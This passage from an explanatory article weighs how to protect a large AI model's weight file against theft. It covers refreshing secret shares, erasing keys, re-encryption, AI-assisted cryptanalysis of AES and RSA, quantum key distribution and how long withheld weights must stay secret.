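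The refresh also depends on someone removing the attacker from the compromised machine, for example by rebooting it. *Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores* (Smith, 2024) calls this unrealistic, because a storage provider may not notice the attacker, may not know how to remove them, or may itself be the thief. In the ten-year example, permanent access to one holder raises the risk from 0.12% to about 7%. With permanent access to two holders, the attacker needs to compromise only one more in any month, and the risk is 97%.

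The owner can deal with this by moving the secret to new holders. In a method that Smith traces to Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia, three of the old holders each split their share into five subshares, one for each new holder. Each new holder multiplies the three subshares they receive by the usual multipliers and adds the results to get a new share. An intruder who is still on A's machine gets none of the new shares. The new group may also have a different size and threshold.

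*On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) presents two attacks on refreshing with zero polynomials in the information-theoretic setting and proves conditions under which it is secure. The paper also concludes that neither this method nor resharing withstands a mobile adversary. That conflicts with Herzberg and colleagues' theorem, probably because the two papers make different assumptions about the attacker. An owner should check which conditions a protocol needs before relying on it.

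### What a refresh costs

In its simplest form, a refresh consists of n(n − 1) messages, each as long as a share. With five holders, that is 20 messages, which add up to 640 bytes for the key and 40 TB for the file. The owner can reduce the traffic by taking part:

| Method | Sharing the key | Sharing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder sends a value to every other | 640 bytes | 40 TB |
| Three old holders reshare to five new ones | 480 bytes | 30 TB |
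| Owner collects three shares and issues five new ones | 256 bytes | 16 TB |
| Owner draws one zero polynomial per block and sends each holder its value | 160 bytes | 10 TB |

The last method never rebuilds the secret, but a thief who breaks into the owner's machine during the refresh can use the values there to update stolen shares. Collecting the shares is riskier because the owner's machine then holds the whole secret.

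The owner also has to help replace key shares kept on paper cards, since a card can't calculate anything. The owner can print five new cards and have the holders burn the old ones.

In the simplest form of refresh, each holder of a file share sends 8 TB, which takes about 18 hours at one gigabit per second. Ten years of monthly refreshes would move 4,800 TB for the file and 77 kilobytes for the key. Smith and colleagues warn that refreshing many data objects in a short time may be impractical for a large archive. Refreshing a single model's file is feasible, though few owners would want to do it every week.

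Refreshing a shared file also conflicts with limits on outgoing traffic. If each site may send only 10 GB a day, one refresh takes 800 days. The owner would have to exempt refresh traffic from the limit, and a thief could then try to hide a copy of a share in that traffic.

### After the ciphertext has gone

Suppose the owner shared only the key. By day 150, the attacker has the ciphertext and A's key share. The owner's options have very different effects:

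| Owner's action on day 150 | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | two more key shares |
| Refresh the key shares | three new key shares from one period |
| Re-encrypt the file, but keep the old key shares | two more old key shares |
| Re-encrypt the file and destroy the old key | a way to break the cipher |

Refreshing the key shares makes the one the attacker took from A useless, but it doesn't change the key. If the owner never refreshes again, the attacker gets B's new share on day 200, C's on day 300 and another on day 400, and can then decrypt the copy from day 0. Monthly refreshes would stop an attacker who needs 100 days for each break-in. But the same key still decrypts the stolen ciphertext, so an attacker who breaks into three holders within the same month, even ten years later, can read it.

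Re-encryption alone doesn't affect the stolen copy, which still opens with the old key. In *ELSA*, Geihs and Buchmann (2018) contrast this with protecting data against tampering (integrity). An owner can prolong that protection by adding a new digital signature before the old one becomes unsafe, but nobody can strengthen the encryption on a copy that an attacker already has.

Key rotation, as companies use the term, often does even less. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a cloud storage design for smaller companies that uses the new key only for new files and keeps the old key so that existing files stay readable. This limits how many files one stolen key can open, but it doesn't protect a file that a thief has already copied.

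Replacing only the master key does not work either. With the CryptoTensors format, the owner could switch to a new master key within seconds by rewriting the file's header, then destroy the old key. But the keys for the blocks of weights would stay the same. An attacker who later obtained the new header and the new master key could recover the block keys and use them to decrypt the ciphertext from day 0. To prevent this, the owner has to re-encrypt all 2 TB under new block keys.

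When the owner has shared the file instead, a refresh is enough. An attacker who copied A's share on day 0 and B's on day 100 has 4 TB of random-looking numbers. Once the holders have refreshed their shares and erased the old ones, those numbers are useless, however much computing power the attacker later acquires. The attacker can still steal three new shares within one period.

### How many shares the owner must erase

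To destroy a split key, the owner has to leave the attacker with fewer than t shares to find. Suppose the attacker has already copied s key shares, and the owner erases e of the other n − s. The attacker can still reach the s copies and the n − s − e shares that remain, which makes n − e in total. This must be at most t − 1, so

e ≥ n − t + 1.

In the 3-of-5 scheme, the owner has to erase at least three shares that the attacker hasn't copied. Erasing a copied share achieves nothing, and the owner usually doesn't know which shares the attacker has copied. The last column shows how many erasures are enough without that knowledge.

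| Shares the attacker has copied | Uncopied shares to erase | Erasures needed if the owner doesn't know which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 |
| 3 | too late | too late |

An owner who fears that the attacker has already reached two holders therefore needs all five to erase their shares, and one forgotten photograph of a card could undo that work. Extra shares that protect the key against loss also make it harder to destroy. In a 5-of-9 scheme, five holders must erase uncopied shares instead of three.

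The rule also applies to the old shares after every refresh. If the attacker has copied A's and B's old shares, and C keeps its old share in a backup after refreshing, the attacker can complete the old set from that backup. AONT-RS has no key shares, so the owner instead encodes the file again with a fresh key and erases at least three old fragments that the attacker hasn't copied.

Erasing shares is useless if the whole key survives somewhere else. The machine that first split the key held all of it, as did every machine that later loaded the model. The key may remain in a memory dump, a log, a virtual machine snapshot or a backup of any of these. The owner can reduce this risk by rebuilding the key only on machines that never write their memory to disk. The owner also has to trust that enough holders erased every copy of their shares, because no holder can prove it.

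The owner should destroy the old key only after making the new ciphertext and checking that it decrypts with the new key shares. Otherwise, a mistake could leave them unable to recover the model. Re-encryption also exposes the unencrypted weights on a loading machine, so doing it on a suspicion is sensible only if the owner trusts that machine.

### Months for an archive, minutes for a model

Smith and colleagues estimate that re-encrypting a large archive takes many months. They divide the size of four tape archives by the speed at which each can read its data. At the same speeds, reading a 2 TB weight file takes minutes:

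| Archive | Size | Reading everything | Reading 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 80 PB | 6.75 months | 7 min |
| European weather centre (ECMWF) | 37.9 PB | 10.35 months | 24 min |
| CERN | 230 PB | 8.3 months | 3 min |
| Pergamum (a hypothetical tape version) | 10 PB | 0.76 months | 7 min |

Writing the new ciphertext at least doubles these times, and reserving capacity for normal work can easily double them again. The weight file would then take 13 to 96 minutes to re-encrypt. Over a 10-gigabit connection, fetching the file and sending it back takes a little under an hour.

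Smith and colleagues' objection to re-encryption therefore matters little for one model. Getting three officers to produce their key shares will probably take longer than re-encrypting the file. An owner with a thousand versions of 2 TB each would need more than two weeks just to fetch them over the same connection, and should re-encrypt the most valuable ones first.

### Vanish and the limits of erasure

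In 2009, Roxana Geambasu and colleagues at the University of Washington presented Vanish, a system designed to make old messages unreadable without anyone erasing them. It encrypted a message, split the key with Shamir's scheme, and stored the shares on random machines in Vuze, a peer-to-peer file-sharing network. Those machines deleted stored entries after about eight hours. Once too few shares remained, nobody, including the sender, could rebuild the key.

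Scott Wolchok and colleagues defeated Vanish in 2010. They joined the network under many false identities and saved the entries they received before these expired. This let them recover the keys to more than 99% of Vanish messages, at roughly a hundredth of the cost the designers had estimated. The network deleted the shares on time, but the attackers had already copied them.

The attack on Vanish took the two steps in reverse order. An attacker could collect everyone's key shares in advance, then wait for an interesting ciphertext. A weight file's owner faces the same risk if key shares are easier to reach than the ciphertext. The owner should therefore refresh the key shares regularly, even if nobody seems to have touched the stored file.

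Vanish was an easy target because anyone could join the network and receive shares. A group of five officers whom the owner chose is much harder to infiltrate. But the owner can't see whether someone has copied a card, just as Vanish users couldn't see who was saving their shares. Destroying a key is most reliable if the owner does it before the attacker has had much time to visit the holders.

### Letting the storage site change the key

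Updatable encryption lets a storage site move a ciphertext to a new key without decrypting it. As Boyd, Davies and colleagues explain in *Fast and Secure Updatable Encryption*, the owner sends the site an update token, which should reveal nothing about the data. The owner of a weight file could therefore change its key without downloading 2 TB or exposing the unencrypted weights on a loading machine.

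However, if one token works for every ciphertext under the old key, a thief who obtains the token can also update the copy from day 0, and the new key then opens that copy. The owner and the storage site would therefore have to erase the token as carefully as the old key.

Speed is another problem. *PRGUE Schemes* (Andreeva and Weninger, 2025) reports that the most secure schemes so far rely entirely on public-key methods, which are much slower than ordinary ciphers. If a scheme needed one exponentiation, a typical public-key operation, for every 32 bytes, a 2 TB file would take 62.5 billion of them. A processor core doing 50,000 a second would need about two weeks. The paper proposes faster schemes built from symmetric methods.

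Schemes that combine updates with other features can also have flaws. Yoshida and Emura (2026), in *On the Security of Public Key Authenticated Encryption with Keyword Search*, examined a scheme from the same year that lets users search encrypted files and update the ciphertexts. They found that the updated ciphertexts leak information about the keywords, and that the attack also works on a related 2023 scheme. The attack targets keyword search, which a weight file doesn't need, so it is only weak evidence against plain updatable encryption. Still, an owner with one model can re-encrypt it in about an hour with a well-tested cipher, so they have little reason to try a newer method.

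### A key can be replaced, the weights cannot

The owner has to take all these measures before the attacker gets a quorum. Herzberg and colleagues note that the obvious defence, replacing the secret itself, isn't available for medical records, wills or trade secrets. The same is true of weights. Replacing an encryption key takes only 32 random bytes and about an hour's work, but once an attacker has read the weights, refreshing every share and destroying every key won't affect the attacker's copy. Even if the owner trains a replacement model, the stolen one will run as well as it did before.

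## How long will a stolen ciphertext stay unreadable without the key?

An attacker who has the ciphertext but never reaches a quorum can keep the copy for decades and wait for someone to break the cipher. If the file itself is split into Shamir shares, no future discovery can get the weights out of two of them. This is the clearest advantage of sharing the file, and its value depends on how long the cipher is likely to last and how long the weights have to stay secret.

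No published attack on AES comes close to letting a thief read the ciphertext without the key. The public-key methods often used to send key shares to their holders are more likely to be broken than AES is.

### Guessing the key

A thief can test a guessed key by decrypting the start of the file, where the header is predictable. On average, the thief will find the right key after trying half of all possible keys. The table assumes a million ordinary chips that each test a trillion keys per second, which is generous to the thief, and a quantum computer that performs a million steps of Grover's algorithm per second.

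| Key length | Ordinary chips | One quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 5.4 trillion years | 460,000 years |
| 256 bits | 1.8 × 10^51 years | 8.5 × 10^24 years |

Grover's algorithm works on all N possible keys at once. Each key has an amplitude, which starts at 1/√N, and the probability that a measurement returns that key is its amplitude squared. Measuring at the start would therefore be no better than a single guess. Each step runs the cipher on all the keys together and raises the correct key's amplitude, at first by about 2/√N. After about (π/4)√N steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the correct key.

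Grover's algorithm is often said to halve the key length, since it lets a quantum computer find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps. But the steps have to run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. To find a 128-bit key within ten years, the thief would need about two billion quantum computers.

Faster computers won't change this soon. If the ordinary chips doubled in speed every two years, a one-year search for a 128-bit key would become possible after about 85 years. A one-year search for the 256-bit key in the running example would become possible after about 340 years, if physics allowed that much growth.

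### The attack of July 2026

AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes by repeating a round of simple operations, ten times with a 128-bit key and 14 times with a 256-bit key. Cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on seven of AES-128's ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800.

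The attacker obtains the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen blocks, all under the same unknown key, and computes a huge table that describes four rounds in the middle of the cipher. They then guess some bytes of the key, calculate inward from both ends, and look for a match in the table. In the previous version, from 2013, the attacker had to repeat the lookup for all 256 values of one key byte.

The model found a way to skip that loop. Denis's *An improved attack on 7-round AES* explains the central formula,

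g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s,

where d is a difference stored in the table, g is the matching difference that the attacker calculates, and s is an unknown byte. The formula holds because one step of AES replaces each byte with its inverse in a field of 256 elements. If v stands for d⁻¹, then every v in a collection becomes s²v ⊕ s, with the same s throughout. The model devised a fingerprint of the collection that stays the same whatever s is, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings as well.

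The work required fell from about 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4. The attack still needs 2^105 chosen blocks, and Denis calculates that transmitting them at 1 TB per second would take about 20 trillion years. The researchers could therefore test it only in parts. In one test on seven-round AES-128, they recovered all 50 planted keys after skipping the two stages that no computer can run at full scale.

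### Why a thief can't choose plaintexts

To get chosen plaintexts, an attacker needs a machine that holds the key and encrypts whatever they send it. A thief with the encrypted weight file has no such machine, because the owner chose the contents, encrypted them once, and erased the key.

The thief also has far too little data for the attack. A 2 TB ciphertext contains 125 billion blocks, or about 2^37, and the attack needs roughly 2^68 times as many.

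At most, the thief knows some of the file's contents, for example because the owner fine-tuned a public model and left many parameters unchanged. In the usual keystream mode, the thief can use those contents to work out some of the cipher's outputs, but the matching inputs are consecutive counter values that the thief did not choose. An owner could undermine this protection by using the same key in a service that encrypts other people's data on request, which is another reason to give each weight file its own key.

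### Can AI break AES?

Denis considers the July result an incremental improvement to an impractical attack. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, agrees that the result poses no threat to AES, and suggests that the model's failure to find anything stronger may matter more than its success.

Aumasson is confident that language models won't break any established scheme. Most public-key methods have a mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit with a clever argument, while cipher designers try to avoid leaving any such structure. He also argues that most attacks on ciphers are variants of one technique, tracking how a difference in the input affects the output, and that researchers have already explored it thoroughly.

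The pace of recent work is a reason for some caution. In Anthropic's first runs, the model's output was that attacks on AES could not be improved, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to try. The final result took about a week and $100,000 of model use. By November, Liu, Jia and colleagues had obtained thirteen results on AES and the hash function Keccak, reported in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), for less than $1,000 of model use, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. One of them solved a public Keccak challenge that had been open for fifteen years.

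Liu and colleagues turned AES-128 into a hash function and looked for collisions. With the cipher reduced to seven rounds, they found one on a laptop in about nine seconds. The attacker in that setting picks all the inputs, including the value that serves as the key, so there is no secret key to recover, unlike when AES encrypts a file.

The attack closest to the thief's situation is described in *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES* (Kara and Balıkçı, 2026). It recovers the key of six-round AES from ciphertext alone, for all key sizes, but only if the plaintext is English text in ASCII, because it relies on the regularities of such text. Weights have regularities too, so someone might adapt the method, but compressing the file before encryption removes most of those regularities. In keystream mode the weights don't pass through the cipher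 at all, which should make such an attack even harder.

Other results from the autumn are further from the mark:

- Kölbl (2026), in *Polytopic Sieving*, reduced the data needed for a practical key recovery, but on four-round AES.
- TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) describes attacks that the Chinese company MiniMax found with an internal model. They concern research designs and challenge problems, not AES.
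- EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers, using AI, extended a statistical test to four rounds of a weakened cipher related to AES. They found no weakness in the full version.

The best known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 under a single key dates from 2011 and saves only about three quarters of the work of guessing the key. That is strong evidence that AES is secure today, but a stolen ciphertext must also withstand attacks that people or machines discover later. Smith and colleagues point out that every computationally secure method assumes P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would not show that AES itself is secure.

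### Recorded key shares

A thief may be able to read the weight file without breaking AES. When the owner sends a key share over the internet, the two machines normally use a public-key method, such as RSA or elliptic curves, to agree on a session key, then encrypt the share under it. Someone who has the ciphertext and recordings of three deliveries can open the weight file by breaking the public-key method, without compromising any holder.

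Quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography much more than they threaten AES. Shor's algorithm would break the first two efficiently, and its running time grows only moderately with key length. Doubling their key length therefore gives little protection, whereas doubling the length of an AES key offsets the speedup an attacker gets from Grover's algorithm.

Ordinary computers are also getting better at breaking RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the public record, 829 bits since 2020, rose to 862 and then 896 bits in September. AI agents had adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit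 keys.

RSA keys today are usually 2,048 bits long. The best published method for factoring numbers this large is the number field sieve. Its standard formula implies that, compared with an 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as hard. Recordings protected by 2,048-bit RSA are therefore safe from factoring for a long time, unless someone finds a better method or builds a large quantum computer.

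Post-quantum methods are meant to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST approved ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys, in 2024, and no practical attack on it is known. But the mathematics behind such methods has been studied less than RSA's. Anthropic notes that SIKE, a rival candidate, was broken in an hour on a laptop. Mythos Preview also found an attack that halves the effective key length of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review. That attack doesn't carry over to ML-KEM. TechNode reports that MiniMax's model recovered 94 private keys in a public challenge for McEliece, another post-quantum encryption method, and that 55 of them had not been recovered before.

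An owner who has to send key shares online can use elliptic curves and ML-KEM together, so that an eavesdropper must break both. Avoiding public-key methods is safer still. Five people can each collect a 32-byte share in person, and at the same meeting the owner can give each of them a separate AES key for later refreshes. The deliveries are then as secure as the file's encryption, which is the most security key sharing can offer.

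### Carrying shares of the file

An eavesdropper can record shares of the file in the same way, so perfect secrecy also requires delivering them without relying on a cipher. Smith and colleagues compare several archive systems and find that POTSHARDS and two others protect stored shares against unlimited computing power but not shares in transit. LINCOS is the only system in their comparison that protects both.

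LINCOS uses quantum key distribution (QKD), in which the sender encodes random bits in very weak pulses of light. An eavesdropper who measures the pulses disturbs them, so the sender and receiver can detect the interference by comparing a sample of their bits. They then distil a key about which the eavesdropper knows practically nothing. They also have to confirm each other's identity, but ordinary cryptography is enough for this because a forger would have to break it during the exchange, not years afterwards.

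Tasdighi and Alléaume (2026), in *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage*, stress that the owner must use the key from quantum key distribution (QKD) as a one-time pad. Using it as an AES key would make secrecy depend on AES again. A 2 TB share therefore needs 2 TB of key, and QKD produces key slowly. In their study, the cheapest network for central Paris supplied at least 40 kilobits per second on each link, and the cheapest networks for the wider region supplied 2,560 kilobits per second.

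| How one 2 TB share travels | Time |
|---|---|
| QKD at 40 kilobits per second | 12.7 years |
| QKD at 2,560 kilobits per second | 72 days |
| Courier with a disk, one-hour trip | 1 hour |

Tasdighi and Alléaume estimate that the equipment for one link costs $100,000 or $200,000, depending on the type, plus $1,000 per kilometre of fibre. The cheaper type is faster over short distances, while the more expensive type can reach beyond 200 km. For five holders, each 20 km from a central machine, the cheaper type comes to $600,000 over ten years. They describe the fibre cost as one year's rent but add it only once. If the owner pays it every year, the ten-year total is $1.5 million.

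These networks use SAFE, a protocol in which a central secure enclave splits the data and refreshes the shares, so each holder needs only one link. To refresh the shares, the enclave collects enough of them to rebuild the file, then sends out new ones. Refreshing the weight file's shares takes about 145 days at 2,560 kilobits per second, so monthly refreshes are impossible.

Quantum key distribution (QKD) suits small secrets much better than weight files. It could deliver a key share in a fraction of a second, but the weights would still depend on AES. Smith and colleagues mention another method, in which the two ends exchange a stream of random data too large for any eavesdropper to store. As of 2024, nobody had tested its practicality since 2005. For a single model, couriers are cheaper and faster than either method, if the owner trusts them not to copy the disks.

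### How long must weights stay secret?

Most commercial weights lose their value quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated on 3 December that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap persists, a thief who needs five years to break the encryption will get a model much worse than those anyone can download for free.

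Some weights need protection for longer. A model trained on a hospital's records may have memorised details about patients, who could be harmed by a leak decades later. The weights may also reveal design choices that competitors haven't worked out, but these probably go out of date almost as fast as the model.

The hardest case is a model that its owner withholds because it has dangerous abilities. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. It says the model could find and exploit flaws in almost every program it was pointed at. A thief who decrypted such a model could run it without the developer's monitoring and could try to train away its refusals. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggests that comparable hacking skills become freely available within a year. In the meantime, software makers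 can fix many of the flaws.

That reasoning fails if comparable models never become public. Governments might prohibit their release, or developers might all decide to withhold them. An old ciphertext could then be one of the few ways for an outsider to get the model's abilities. If those abilities pose a danger that society can't easily guard against, such as help with making a biological weapon, the weights might have to stay secret for decades. An owner who withholds a model for such a reason can't know in advance whether comparable models will become public, and so should plan to protect the weights for longer than the model's commercial life.

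The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for such planning. Suppose the weights must stay secret for x years after each delivery, and the owner keeps sending key shares under RSA or elliptic curves for y more years. If someone can break those methods within x + y years, some recorded shares will become readable too early. If the weights must stay secret for two years and switching methods takes one year, the owner has to worry about a break within three years. An owner who needs 30 years of secrecy should already have switched.

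### Two ciphers instead of one

An owner who doubts that AES will last can encrypt the file twice, for example with AES-256 and then with ChaCha20, which has a very different design. The thief then has to break both ciphers. The ciphertext stays practically the same length, the second encryption takes a few minutes, and each holder's key share grows from 32 to 64 bytes. Smith and colleagues describe an archive system, ArchiveSafeLT, that layers ciphers this way.

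The two layers of encryption must use independent keys. If the owner derives both keys from one short seed, anyone who recovers the seed can remove both layers. The order of the ciphers can also matter. Ueli Maurer and James Massey proved in 1993 that a chain of ciphers with independent keys is at least as hard to break as the first cipher, but not always as hard as the strongest one. With two keystream ciphers the order makes no difference, because each one only combines its keystream with the file by exclusive-or, so the combination is at least as strong as the stronger of the two.

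A second layer of encryption doesn't help if the attacker can get both keys the same way, whether from three compromised holders or from three recorded deliveries. Adding a second layer or re-encrypting the file also doesn't protect a copy that a thief already has.

Encrypting the file with two ciphers doesn't protect against a discovery that breaks many ciphers at once. Suppose the owner thinks each cipher has an independent 2% chance of failing while the weights still matter. The chance that both fail is 0.04%. If there is also a 1% chance of a mathematical advance that breaks both together, the total is about 1%, and adding a third or fourth cipher would hardly reduce it. An owner who can't accept that risk has to split the weight file itself into secret shares, using truly random coefficients and couriers to carry the shares.
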